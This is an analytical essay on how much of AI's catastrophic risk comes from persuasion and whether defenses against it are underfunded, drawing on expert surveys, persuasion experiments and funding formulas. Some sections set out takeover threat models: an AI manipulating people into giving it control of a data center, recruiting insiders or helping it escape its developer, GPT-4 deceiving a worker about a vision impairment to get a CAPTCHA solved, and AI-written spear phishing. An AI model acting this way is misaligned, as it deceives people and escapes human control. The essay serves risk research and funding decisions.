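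The OpenAI Foundation's most visible support for the information ecosystem comes from its community fund. In October 2026, the foundation awarded another $50 million to 163 nonprofits, with local journalism as one of three priorities, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). If a third of the money went to journalism, that would be about $17 million, as much as the best estimate of all other private donors' funding for resistance to AI persuasion.

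It belongs only in the wide count, along with Press Forward. An earlier grant went to the Lenfest Institute to train local reporters to use AI tools responsibly. That may help a small newspaper survive, but it doesn't automatically teach reporters to investigate AI. A newsroom that depends on a company's model for its daily work may also find it harder to notice when the model is wrong.

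## How much of the risk comes from persuasion: surveys and experiments

Whether donors and governments spend too little on defenses against persuasion depends partly on how much of AI's risk comes from persuasion. One of the most detailed comparisons of AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and lost privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

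The researchers used the Delphi method, which collects anonymous judgments over several rounds. Experts gave their first answers and reasons in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw how the others had answered and could revise their own answers. Because the answers were anonymous, a famous professor's view carried no extra weight. The later rounds let experts correct answers based on a misread definition. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

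For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030, so 10 points on the top level meant a 10% chance of catastrophe. The guidance that MIT FutureTech reproduces defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts answered once for the current path and once assuming that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

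### What the experts thought of each risk

Three of the 24 risks concern information. *Disinformation and influence* is the large-scale use of AI for propaganda, surveillance or censorship. *Loss of consensus reality* occurs when personalized misinformation pollutes the information environment until people no longer share a picture of the world. *False information* covers AI systems that inadvertently mislead people.

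*Weapons and cyberattacks* covers people who use AI to attack others, including with biological weapons. *Dangerous capabilities* combines eight abilities, any of which could let AI cause mass harm, whether or not a person intends it. They include persuasion, deception, political strategy, weapons development and hacking.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, current path | With mitigations |
|---|---:|---:|
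| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Disinformation and influence | Roughly 5–18% | 5–10% |
| Loss of consensus reality | Roughly 5–18% | 5–10% |

The ranges in the table are inferred from the written results. With mitigations, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%, so the three information risks must lie between 5% and 10%. The current-path ranges are less precise. The information risks were not among the four largest reductions, which were between 8 and 10 percentage points, so they probably fell by no more than about 8 points, from 18% at most. Since 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10% on the current path, the true figures are more likely to be in the upper half of the range.

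The experts thus considered weapons and cyberattacks more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe, but probably not several times more likely. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, running from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 8.9% to 18.1% for false information.

The gap nearly disappears in another question, which asked every expert to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities each got 21.6%. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick risks that are prominent in the news, or care about harms that the severity scale misses. Both seem plausible. A person can also be very concerned about disinformation because it is already happening, without thinking it will kill a million people.

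### Computing a rough risk share

A risk share is one route's expected harm divided by the expected harm of all the routes in the comparison. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by how bad it would be. If every catastrophe is equally bad, the harm cancels out and only the probabilities matter:

risk share of persuasion = persuasion probabilities ÷ (persuasion probabilities + all other probabilities)

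The figures with mitigations are easier to use because their ranges are narrower. This estimate counts disinformation and loss of consensus reality as persuasion, and excludes false information because it is inadvertent. If the two persuasion risks are at 5% each, they add up to 10%, while weapons and dangerous capabilities add up to 24%. Persuasion's share of the combined total is then 10 ÷ 34, or 29%. If the two risks are at 10% each, the share is 20 ÷ 44, or 45%.

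But some of the dangerous capabilities involve persuasion. If persuasion accounts for one eighth of that category, 1.5 points move from one side of the comparison to the other. If deception and political strategy also count, the shift is 4.5 points. The comparison could also include all 24 risks. Seven have known figures with mitigations, which total 74, and the other 17 are each between 5 and 10.

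| What the calculation includes | Persuasion's share |
|---|---:|
| Two information risks, against weapons and dangerous capabilities | 29–45% |
| The same, with an eighth of dangerous capabilities counted as persuasion | 34–49% |
| The same, with three eighths counted as persuasion | 43–56% |
| Two information risks, against all 24 | 4–12% |
| Disinformation and influence alone, against all 24 | 2–6% |

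The same survey can therefore support a share of 2% or 56%, depending on choices the experts never made, and no row gives the true figure. The first row is better than the last two for comparing the two kinds of defense, because the full list includes environmental damage, unemployment and other harms that neither kind is meant to prevent. But the first row also makes persuasion look important by leaving out most other harms.

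### Why the calculation is fragile

The probabilities overlap because a single disaster can count toward several risks. On the current path, 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which adds up to at least 180%. If a small group used AI to fake an emergency, shut down the power grid and take over a government, experts on disinformation, cyberattacks and power centralization could all have included it in their estimates. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the probabilities into one figure for this reason. Dividing one probability by the sum of the others has the same problem, so the table above is only useful for showing how much the answer can vary.

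The number of categories also affects the result. Information problems have three categories, while biological weapons, autonomous weapons and hacking share one. If the researchers had split the weapons and cyberattacks category in two, and the experts had given each half a 10% chance, the share in the first row would have fallen from 29–45% to 24–38% with no change in the actual risks.

The survey also counts events as catastrophes when nobody gains power from them, such as a computer worm that costs businesses $100 billion or a worldwide breakdown of trust in which people can no longer tell what is true. An authoritarian takeover of one country ranks one level lower, as severe, unless it also causes harm that meets a criterion for catastrophe. The experts' answers on disinformation may therefore mostly concern a confused and divided public, which is a serious problem but not the persuasion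 route.

Some of the risk from persuasion is probably counted under other categories. The definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* include manipulation among the methods a misaligned AI might use to seek power. An AI that persuaded people to give it control of a data center would fit better under misalignment or dangerous capabilities than under disinformation. If the owner of a popular chatbot used it to win over officials, experts might have counted that risk under power centralization.

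The assumption that all catastrophes are equally bad is also hard to defend. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million, although both fall in the top level of their scale. Treating the two information risks as twice as harmful would raise the first row to 45–62%. But a pandemic made with AI's help could also kill far more than a million people, and we can't tell from the survey which route would do more harm at its worst.

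Experts rated only the risks they knew about. Ninety-six reported expertise in disinformation and influence, and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. If people who study weapons are generally more pessimistic than people who study propaganda, part of the gap reflects who answered. Experts who volunteer for such a survey may also worry more than their colleagues, but that would distort the shares only if it affected some fields more than others.

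Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, presented the results on an online forum, where a reader named Vasco Grilo raised another doubt by asking how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk and not only AI. If they barely changed, AI might not be adding much danger, and people might be connecting it with dangers that existed anyway. This doubt matters a lot for disinformation, which states practiced long before chatbots, and less for an AI that pursues power for itself, a danger that wouldn't exist without AI.

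The drop between the two scenarios also does not measure how easy each risk is to reduce. The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by 10 points, which may be because good defenses exist, because people have already started building them, or because a high number has more room to fall. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart, and each expert had to imagine what the mitigations would be.

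### Surveys that ask about takeover or extinction

An older survey was better designed to estimate each scenario's share of the risk. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) told researchers to assume that an AI catastrophe had permanently ruined humanity's future, and asked how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. The answers therefore have to add up to 100%, and minor disasters don't count. Of the 135 people working on AI safety and governance whom they invited, 75 replied.

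The survey's scenarios included a single superintelligent system that takes over, many AI systems that gradually gain influence, an economy that pursues easily measured targets until humans lose control, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse. Persuasion was not a separate scenario, though an AI could use it in nearly all of them, so respondents who thought it was crucial had no specific place to say so. The researchers surveyed disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

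The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents answered before ChatGPT existed, when few people had had a long conversation with a capable AI. Someone could repeat it at little cost with persuasion as one of the scenarios. The answers would still be guesses, but they would at least address how much of the risk comes from persuasion.

Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates than expert surveys, but they don't divide the risk by route either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median specialist saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) saw a chance of about 0.4%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

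These figures are hard to compare with the 2026 survey. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament estimates for 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%, but one of the tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. A lower overall risk also doesn't imply a lower share for persuasion, because if superforecasters think every route is ten times less likely than the specialists do, persuasion's share is the same for both groups.

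None of these surveys reports what share of the risk comes from takeover mainly through persuasion. Anyone who quotes a percentage is relying on personal judgment or a calculation like the one above.

### How persuasive AI is in experiments

Experiments give firmer evidence, though on a much narrower question. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had about 1,200 people take an online quiz, with bonuses for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted during the quiz with a persuader trying to steer them toward a particular answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The persuader was either a person, who could also earn a bonus, or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

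People chose the persuader's answer about 68% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 60% when it was a human. The difference was largest, at about 10 percentage points, when the persuader was arguing for a wrong answer. The human persuaders were motivated amateurs, and a skilled salesperson or an experienced spy might have done better.

Claude's messages were about three times as long as the humans'. An AI can write a detailed argument in seconds, while a person who has to type one may settle for a sentence. Some of Claude's advantage may come from speed and length more than from a deeper understanding of people. If so, a platform might be able to reduce that advantage by limiting how much an account writes and how fast. Such limits would be less useful when the AI is the user's own assistant, because people want quick and thorough answers from it.

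*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a much larger study, supports the idea that the amount of information matters. Almost 77,000 people in Britain each discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Researchers from the AI Security Institute worked on the study. The models that made the most factual claims in a conversation tended to change people's views the most. Telling a model to use many facts worked better than telling it to appeal to values or tell stories.

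The most persuasive setup shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Around 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. In general, the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less truthful. Defenders can look for false claims, which anyone with a good reference source can check. But a careful AI could persuade people by selecting only true facts that support its case.

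Studies disagree about how much personal information helps an AI persuade someone. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, job and politics, the odds that the opponent would move toward its side were about 80% higher than in a debate between two people. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point on average.

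The larger study is the better guide to mass persuasion, but both studies gave the model only a few details about each person. A chatbot that someone has confided in for a year would have much more information, including what the person fears and whom they trust. That information would probably be of some use in manipulating them. No experiment on this scale has tested this, and doing so ethically would be hard.

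The models in these experiments are also far behind those of late 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model adds about 1.6 points of persuasion, and that training a model specifically to persuade can add more. Today's best models are therefore probably more persuasive than those in the published studies, but that trend alone does not suggest an AI that can convince anyone of anything.

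### How long the effects last

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants again after a month, 36% to 42% of the original shift remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. That is still a lot for one conversation of less than ten minutes, and people who use a chatbot every day could hear the argument again before the effect wore off.

Some changes in belief last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,200 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The AI argued against the evidence each person gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was about as large two months later.

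This result is good news for information-ecosystem resilience because it shows that a conversation with an AI can help people reject false beliefs. The effect may have lasted partly because nearly all the AI's claims in the study were true, so people who looked into the matter later would find more evidence for them. People who check a lie are more likely to find evidence against it, but a lie about something nobody can easily check, such as an official's private intentions, might last just as long as a correction.

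How long persuasion lasts may also matter less for a takeover than for an election. A manipulator who wants a password needs the target's trust for only a minute, whereas a campaign has to keep voters on its side until polling day.

### The network tests

The evidence on hacking looks very different. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in December 2026, describes tests on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network where an AI can practice attacks without harming anyone. The two OpenAI models took over the network in every run that finished, with no human help. The institute had secured the network and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original research to find weaknesses. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

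Progress was also fast. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take over this network, and a model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April. The experts in the Delphi survey gave their last answers in November 2025, before any of this happened. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the survey, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that coding and hacking are among AI's fastest-growing abilities. If the experts answered again today, many would presumably raise their estimates for cyberattacks, which would lower persuasion's share of the risk even if the risk from persuasion had not changed.

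The tests had limits. The institute turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended. A real company might notice the intrusion and disconnect its machines. Breaking into one company also falls far short of gaining power over a country. Still, the models completed an entire attack, while the persuasion experiments measured how far people's answers moved on a scale.

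Part of this contrast comes from what researchers are allowed to test. They can build a fake company and let an AI destroy it, but they can't let an AI try to recruit real officials for a coup, so they can only study harmless substitutes such as quizzes and political opinions. Evidence for the persuasion route will therefore probably look weaker than evidence for hacking even if the two are equally dangerous. The missing evidence is a reason to be uncertain about persuasion, but only a weak reason to think the risk is small.

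### From changing an opinion to recruiting an accomplice

Someone whose survey answer moves ten points toward an argument may still refuse to act on it. Changing an answer about tax policy has no consequences for the participant, while someone who helps an AI escape its developer, or lets a small group into a government building, could lose their job, their freedom or their life. The people whose help would matter most also have training, rules to follow and colleagues to ask, unlike a participant alone with a chatbot.

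Average effects are a poor guide to recruitment for another reason, which favors the manipulator. A takeover might require large changes in only a few people, whereas an election campaign requires small changes in millions. If an AI talked with 100 million users and could persuade one in 100,000 to do something seriously harmful for it, it could recruit 1,000 people, but their effect on the average opinion would be far too small for an ordinary experiment to detect.

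Most of those 1,000 would be of little use, though, because very few people have the right job, such as running a data center or guarding a weapons store. An AI that needs a particular engineer has to persuade that engineer, or one of a handful of colleagues with the same access, rather than the most gullible of its users.

Failed attempts also risk exposing the AI. If each person who refuses has a 1% chance of reporting the approach, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 people who refuse will report it. Hidden manipulation lowers this risk because targets may not realize they are being recruited. Asking each person for a small favor that looks innocent by itself would also lower it.

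Trust may also build in ways that short experiments miss. Spies and cult leaders usually spend months on a recruit, beginning with friendship and small requests. An AI could do this with thousands of people at once without tiring. But a long relationship also gives the target more chances to notice contradictions and gives friends more time to intervene. I don't think anyone can say with much confidence which effect is stronger.

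A better test would measure actions with real consequences over a longer period. Researchers could ask a company's staff to agree in advance to a security exercise that would start at an undisclosed time during the year. An AI would then spend several weeks trying to get some of them to break a rule in a harmless way, such as by sharing a dummy password. This would still be far from a coup, but closer to one than a quiz is. Researchers could also compare different kinds of training to see whether any help.

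### Persuasion as a step in other routes

Phishing is the clearest example of persuasion being used to carry out another kind of attack. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers. About 54% clicked the link in emails written by an AI that had researched them online and tailored the message to them. Emails by human experts had the same click rate, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. In a real attack, one click can be enough to let an intruder into a network.

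An AI that began this way might go on to steal money, rent computers and hire people for physical work it couldn't do itself. In an early test, GPT-4 got an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have a vision impairment. Someone planning a biological attack could use AI to invent a convincing research institute when a DNA company asks who the customer is. Surveys would most likely count these plans as cyberattacks, misalignment and bioweapons, even if the plans would have failed without the deception.

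To see how much this affects a risk share, imagine 100 equally likely takeovers, of which 10 need only persuasion, 40 need only technical attacks, and 50 need both.

| Kind of takeover | Number | Stopped if persuasion always fails | Stopped if technical attacks always fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Persuasion only | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Technical attack only | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Both needed | 50 | 50 | 50 |
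| Total | 100 | 60 | 90 |

Persuasion's share of the risk here could fairly be 10%, 35% or 60%. The 10% figure counts only takeovers that need persuasion and nothing else, the 35% figure splits the mixed cases equally, and the 60% figure counts every takeover that needs persuasion. The last two columns add up to 150 because mixed attacks, which either defense could stop, count in both.

No real defense is perfect, and an attacker blocked from using one method may switch to another. If hacking becomes as cheap as the December tests suggest, fewer attackers will need to trick an employee to get into a network. But if companies respond by making their systems much harder to break into, tricking employees may again become the easiest way in.

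## Whether defenses against AI persuasion are underfunded relative to the risk

Estimates of persuasion's share of AI risk range from a few percent to more than half, depending on how the risks are grouped. Whether defenses against persuasion are underfunded also depends on total current spending on them and how much an extra dollar would achieve.

### The funders side by side

This table gives both the narrow and the wide count. "Perhaps" marks a rough estimate from staff numbers or an assumed split.

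| Funder | Chokepoint, narrow | Information, narrow | Chokepoint, wide | Information, wide | General AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1.3–12.2 million | $8.5–10.5 million, mostly planned | Same | Same | Most of over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $5.6 million | $1.3 million | Same | Same | Up to $29 million |
| Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and GTR | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Part of about $400 million |
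| Other private funders | None found | $0.5 million | None found | $5 million | Not totaled |
| AI companies | $1.1 billion, mostly credits | No figure | At least the same | Perhaps $30 million | Mostly unpublished |
| OpenAI Foundation | Perhaps $33 million | None announced | Same | Perhaps $17 million | Perhaps $33 million |
| United States | None, or $235 million with chip controls | None | $12.7 billion | $60 million before the closures | Not totaled |
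| Britain | £130 million | Perhaps £1 million | Not totaled | Not totaled | £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised |
| European Union | None found | None found | €156 million | €16 million | Not totaled |
| Sweden and France | None found | None found | Not totaled | $10 million and perhaps €5 million | Not totaled |

The sums come from different years and mix payments with pledges. "Other private funders" covers Lightcone Commons, the prizes and small grants for reasoning tools, and the democracy foundations' most relevant awards. It excludes the rest of the money pledged to Humanity AI and Press Forward.

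No funder in the table publishes a budget for defenses against AI persuasion. Most of the money in the narrow information column is for a single planned program, Coefficient's call for forecasting and reasoning tools. Where AI safety donors publish enough detail to tell, general work gets far more than either kind of defense.

The funders differ most on cybersecurity. Governments and AI companies spend heavily on it, while private AI safety donors make few explicit grants for it. One reason may be that cybersecurity has customers. A hospital knows it needs a firewall and can budget for one, but hardly any organization employs someone to buy protection against a persuasive chatbot.

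The information ecosystem's share of the money depends heavily on what the comparison includes. General AI safety work is left out of every row here:

| Money included | Information ecosystem's share |
|---|---:|
| Private donors' explicit grants and plans | 36–63% |
| The same, without Coefficient's planned forecasting and reasoning grants | 11–25% |
| All narrow-count money, including British programs and AI companies' pledges | About 1% |
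| US federal spending in 2025, wide count | 0.5% |

The first row is weak evidence that persuasion defenses have enough money, because it is based mainly on forecasting tools, which offer little protection from manipulation. The last row is also weak evidence that they have too little, because it includes the firewalls at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The two middle rows are more useful, though the third counts companies' credits at full price.

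### When spending should match risk

A route with 20% of the risk should get 20% of the money only under certain conditions, which a little algebra makes clear.

Suppose persuasion accounts for a share p of the total risk and all other routes for the remaining 1 − p. Funders spend x dollars on the first and y dollars on the rest. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending on a route removes the same amount of risk. The total risk removed, up to a constant, is then

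p × a × ln(x) + (1 − p) × b × ln(y)

Here a and b measure tractability, or how large a part of a route's risk disappears when spending on it grows by a given proportion. An extra dollar removes p × a ÷ x of the risk if it goes to persuasion and (1 − p) × b ÷ y if it goes elsewhere. In the best division of a fixed budget these two amounts are equal. If they weren't, moving a dollar from one side to the other would remove more risk. Setting them equal gives

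x ÷ y = (p × a) ÷ ((1 − p) × b)

Each route should get money in proportion to its share of the risk times its tractability. If the routes are equally tractable, persuasion's share of spending should match its share of the risk.

Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy tried to equalize the value of the last dollar spent on each cause in its global health portfolio. It did not use this method for its work on catastrophic risks, where it is much harder to measure the benefits of different grants in a common unit.

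### What a small budget implies

The formula also works in reverse. If someone knows the risk share p and the spending share s, the relative tractability that would justify the current split is

a ÷ b = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p]

If persuasion accounts for 20% of the risk and defenses against it receive 2% of the spending, the ratio of persuasion spending to other spending is about 0.02, and the ratio of other risk to persuasion risk is 4. Their product is about 0.08, so a funder who divides money this way acts as if defenses against persuasion were about a twelfth as tractable as the others. If the two are equally tractable, the next dollar spent on defenses against persuasion would remove about twelve times as much risk as a dollar spent on the others.

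*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* offers a way to check whether persuasion could be that much harder to defend against. Its baseline is a problem where doubling the resources would solve an expected 10% of it. If other defenses are at this baseline and defenses against persuasion are a twelfth as tractable, doubling the money for them would remove about 0.8% of the risk from persuasion. Ten doublings, from $10 million to about $10 billion, would remove only about 8%.

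That is a very pessimistic view of a field that has barely begun, but it isn't absurd. According to the same article, most problems should lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, so two could easily differ by a factor of twelve. Probably no funder has thought about persuasion and chosen this number, either. A small budget can result from a shortage of grantmakers as easily as from a judgment about tractability.

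Other values of p and s give very different answers:

| Risk share (p) | Spending share 0.5% | Spending share 2% | Spending share 10% | Spending share 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.39 | 2.1 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 1.0 |

Numbers below 1 mean funders act as if persuasion is harder to defend against than the other routes, and numbers above 1 mean the opposite. If persuasion is 5% of the risk and defenses against it get 10% of the money, they are overfunded unless they are unusually effective. At the lowest spending shares, though, these defenses look underfunded for every risk share in the table.

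Advocates of other small causes make a similar argument. Michael Dickens, in a review of AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities, suggests there may be a 20% chance that an AI aligned with human wishes would still turn out badly for animals. Work on that problem gets less than 5% as much money as AI safety, so Dickens concludes that an additional dollar may do more good there. A donor with $10 million to spare could choose among several such causes.

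It's also fairly easy to make a problem look neglected by defining it narrowly. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. For example, protecting data centers gets plenty of money, but protecting their engineers from persuasive chatbots gets almost none. *Against neglectedness* argues that even a quick look at what people could do about a problem is better evidence than how little they spend on it. A low number in the table is a reason to check what people could do about that problem.

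### Why a donor should count everyone's money

The x and y in the formula are total spending by all funders, because returns diminish no matter who paid for the earlier work. Suppose other funders spend $2 million on defenses against persuasion and $98 million on other routes, and a new donor has $50 million to give. With a risk share of 20% and equal tractability, persuasion defenses should get $30 million of the combined $150 million, so the new donor should give them $28 million, or 56% of the new money.

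A donor who instead applied the 20% rule to the new money alone would give $10 million. Persuasion would then have $12 million, or 8% of the total, still well short of 20%. If other funders were already spending $40 million of their $100 million on persuasion, the new donor should give persuasion nothing. Someone with only $100,000 can't noticeably change either total, so the best plan is to put all of it wherever the next dollar does the most good.

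Counting everyone's money again raises the choice between the narrow and wide counts. 80,000 Hours separates direct effort, by people trying to solve a problem, from indirect effort, by people who help with it while doing something else. It suggests counting only direct effort, then lowering the tractability estimate if indirect effort has already taken the easy opportunities. The distinction matters a great deal for cyber hardening because AI safety donors give it only a few million dollars, while ordinary cybersecurity budgets have already paid for much of what the donors' next million would buy. The information ecosystem also gets indirect help from sources such as newspapers and banks' fraud training, but little of it prepares anyone for weeks of conversation with a manipulative AI.

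### Where the formula breaks down

The assumption of logarithmic returns has some support. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cites data on drug approvals, the history of research and how production costs fall with experience. The theory behind it assumes a field with many separate problems, whose difficulty varies enormously and has little to do with how useful the solutions are. If people mostly solve the easy ones first, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same benefit as the one before.

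The logarithm is only an approximation. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and people work on all of them at once. An extra unit of effort in this example is worth about a quarter as much after 1,000 units as after 200, whereas a logarithm implies a fifth.

The approximation is worst for fields that are just beginning, as persuasion defenses are. Taken literally, the formula makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, but real projects often need a minimum amount before they achieve anything. A reader of the article on tractability gives the example of the search for a COVID vaccine. Increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million would have made almost no difference, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a difference.

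Returns can also fall more slowly than a logarithm. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* describes a more general curve, in which the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ x^η. A logarithm is the case where η equals 1. Open Philanthropy treats grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that funds global health programs. The best division of money becomes

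x ÷ y = [(p × a) ÷ ((1 − p) × b)]^(1/η)

If persuasion accounts for 20% of the risk, a and b are equal, and η takes GiveWell's value, defenses against persuasion should get about 2.4% of the money. That is close to the 2% share that implied a twelvefold gap earlier. The share is so small because, when returns fall slowly, it makes sense to put nearly all the money into the larger problem.

GiveWell's curve probably doesn't fit research on persuasion. A health charity can often give the same treatment to another million children at a similar cost, while a small research field has a limited number of good experiments to run. But the example still shows that a small share of spending can be right even when a route is no harder to defend than the rest.

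Intuition isn't much help in choosing between these curves. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three projects, each meant to prevent a different disaster. Each additional dollar for a project reduced its risk by the same amount, and the aim was to survive all three disasters. The best plan was often to concentrate the money on one or two risks, but people spread it more evenly.

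People also gave too little to the risks they were least likely to survive. Because the chances of surviving each risk multiply, raising one from 4% to 9% can help more than raising another from 40% to 80%. This effect nearly disappears when every risk is small. If the world has a 98% chance of surviving persuasion and a 92% chance of surviving everything else, cutting either risk by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival to about 91.1%.

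### The case for more money

In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (May 2026), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that protecting people's minds from AI should become a cause in its own right. Steinhardt defines cognitive security, a concept close to epistemic security, as people's ability to keep control of their beliefs and actions. AI could undermine it by becoming extremely persuasive, by drawing people away from reality, or by getting very good at blackmail and fakery.

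Some of the harm from AI persuasion has already happened. There are many reports of people developing delusions after long conversations with chatbots, including people with no history of mental illness. An employee at the engineering firm Arup wired $25.6 million to scammers in 15 transactions after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Steinhardt stresses that the employee was a typical finance professional, and expects more and more people to become vulnerable as AI improves.

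None of these cases involves anyone gaining power on a catastrophic scale. The Arup fraud comes closest because it got a trained employee who controlled a lot of money to act, whereas most experiments only measure whether people change their answers. But the fraud relied more on impersonation than argument, and a rule requiring employees to call back on a known number might have stopped it.

Steinhardt also argues that incentives favor influencing people over protecting them. Governments may want to control their citizens, developers want people to keep using their products, and advertisers want them to buy things. No comparable group makes money by keeping people hard to manipulate. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) adds that AI makes it cheaper to exert influence, while institutions still find it expensive to respond. If that continues, a budget that is adequate now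 will buy less protection over time.

A much larger group made a related case in June 2026. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could weaken society's ability to form accurate beliefs. The first is persuasion and manipulation. The second is cognitive offloading, where people let AI do their thinking and lose the ability to do it themselves. The third is feedback loops, where people and AI systems learn from each other's output until everyone draws on a narrower range of ideas.

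The paper's 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and several of the people who ran the main persuasion experiments. They think the three processes probably reinforce one another. For instance, an AI can more easily manipulate someone who no longer checks its reasoning. They also suggest that society's ability to deal with other dangers, from AI or otherwise, may depend on how well its institutions can still work out what is true.

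This is a stronger argument for spending on the information ecosystem than for assigning persuasion a high share of the risk. Cognitive offloading and feedback loops can do great damage without anyone trying to gain power. But spending that makes people better at judging claims could reduce all three problems, and a fair estimate of its value should include those benefits. The formula omits them because it counts only how much each dollar reduces the risk from one route.

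Forethought adds a reason to spend early. An institution needs years to earn a reputation for being right, so one that people will trust in 2030 may have to start now. There may also be a period when nobody knows which side AI advice will favor in many political disputes, and people might then agree on how to tell whether that advice is reliable. Once they know which side it favors, those who dislike the answers will have a reason to reject the method. If Forethought is right, some of this work will become much harder with time, even with more money.

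### Uncertain results and few places to give

The most direct argument against more funding is that nobody knows what works. Hardly anyone has tested a defense against a long, friendly and manipulative conversation. People also may not want the defenses, and a tool that flags misleading arguments can't help someone who turns it off because they enjoy those arguments. *AI for epistemics* suggests that most of the task may be getting more people to try to understand things accurately.

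In one encouraging experiment, a conversation with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Forethought also describes a defense that researchers could test now, which is to train an AI to point out arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. A trial could show whether people who get these warnings make fewer mistakes.

Uncertainty is also a reason to run experiments before funding anything large. Suppose $5 million of trials has a one-in-five chance of finding a method that would cut the risk from persuasion by a tenth. The expected reduction in that risk is 2%, though putting the method into use would cost extra. Even if the trials fail, the next funder will know more about how tractable the problem is than anyone does today.

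Some of these studies will get harder to run. To measure what years of chatbot use do to people, researchers need a comparison group that rarely uses chatbots, and fewer people will agree to that as AI becomes part of ordinary work. Economists have studied social media by paying a random group of Facebook users to stop using it. The same method could work for AI companions now, but may be too expensive in five years.

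Steinhardt wants to supplement such studies with simulated people, so that testers can compare many models quickly. But a good simulation of how people respond to an AI would also help someone build a more manipulative AI. However, a large AI company can already experiment on millions of real users, so the simulation would probably help outside testers who have no users more.

Even a donor who accepts all this may find few organizations to fund. Another reader of the article on tractability looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, but gave up because no organizations seemed to be working on it. The reader concluded that an extremely neglected field may have no way to absorb money. Defense against AI persuasion is not quite that neglected, but a sudden $100 million would probably still go to weak projects or to strong groups for work they already planned.

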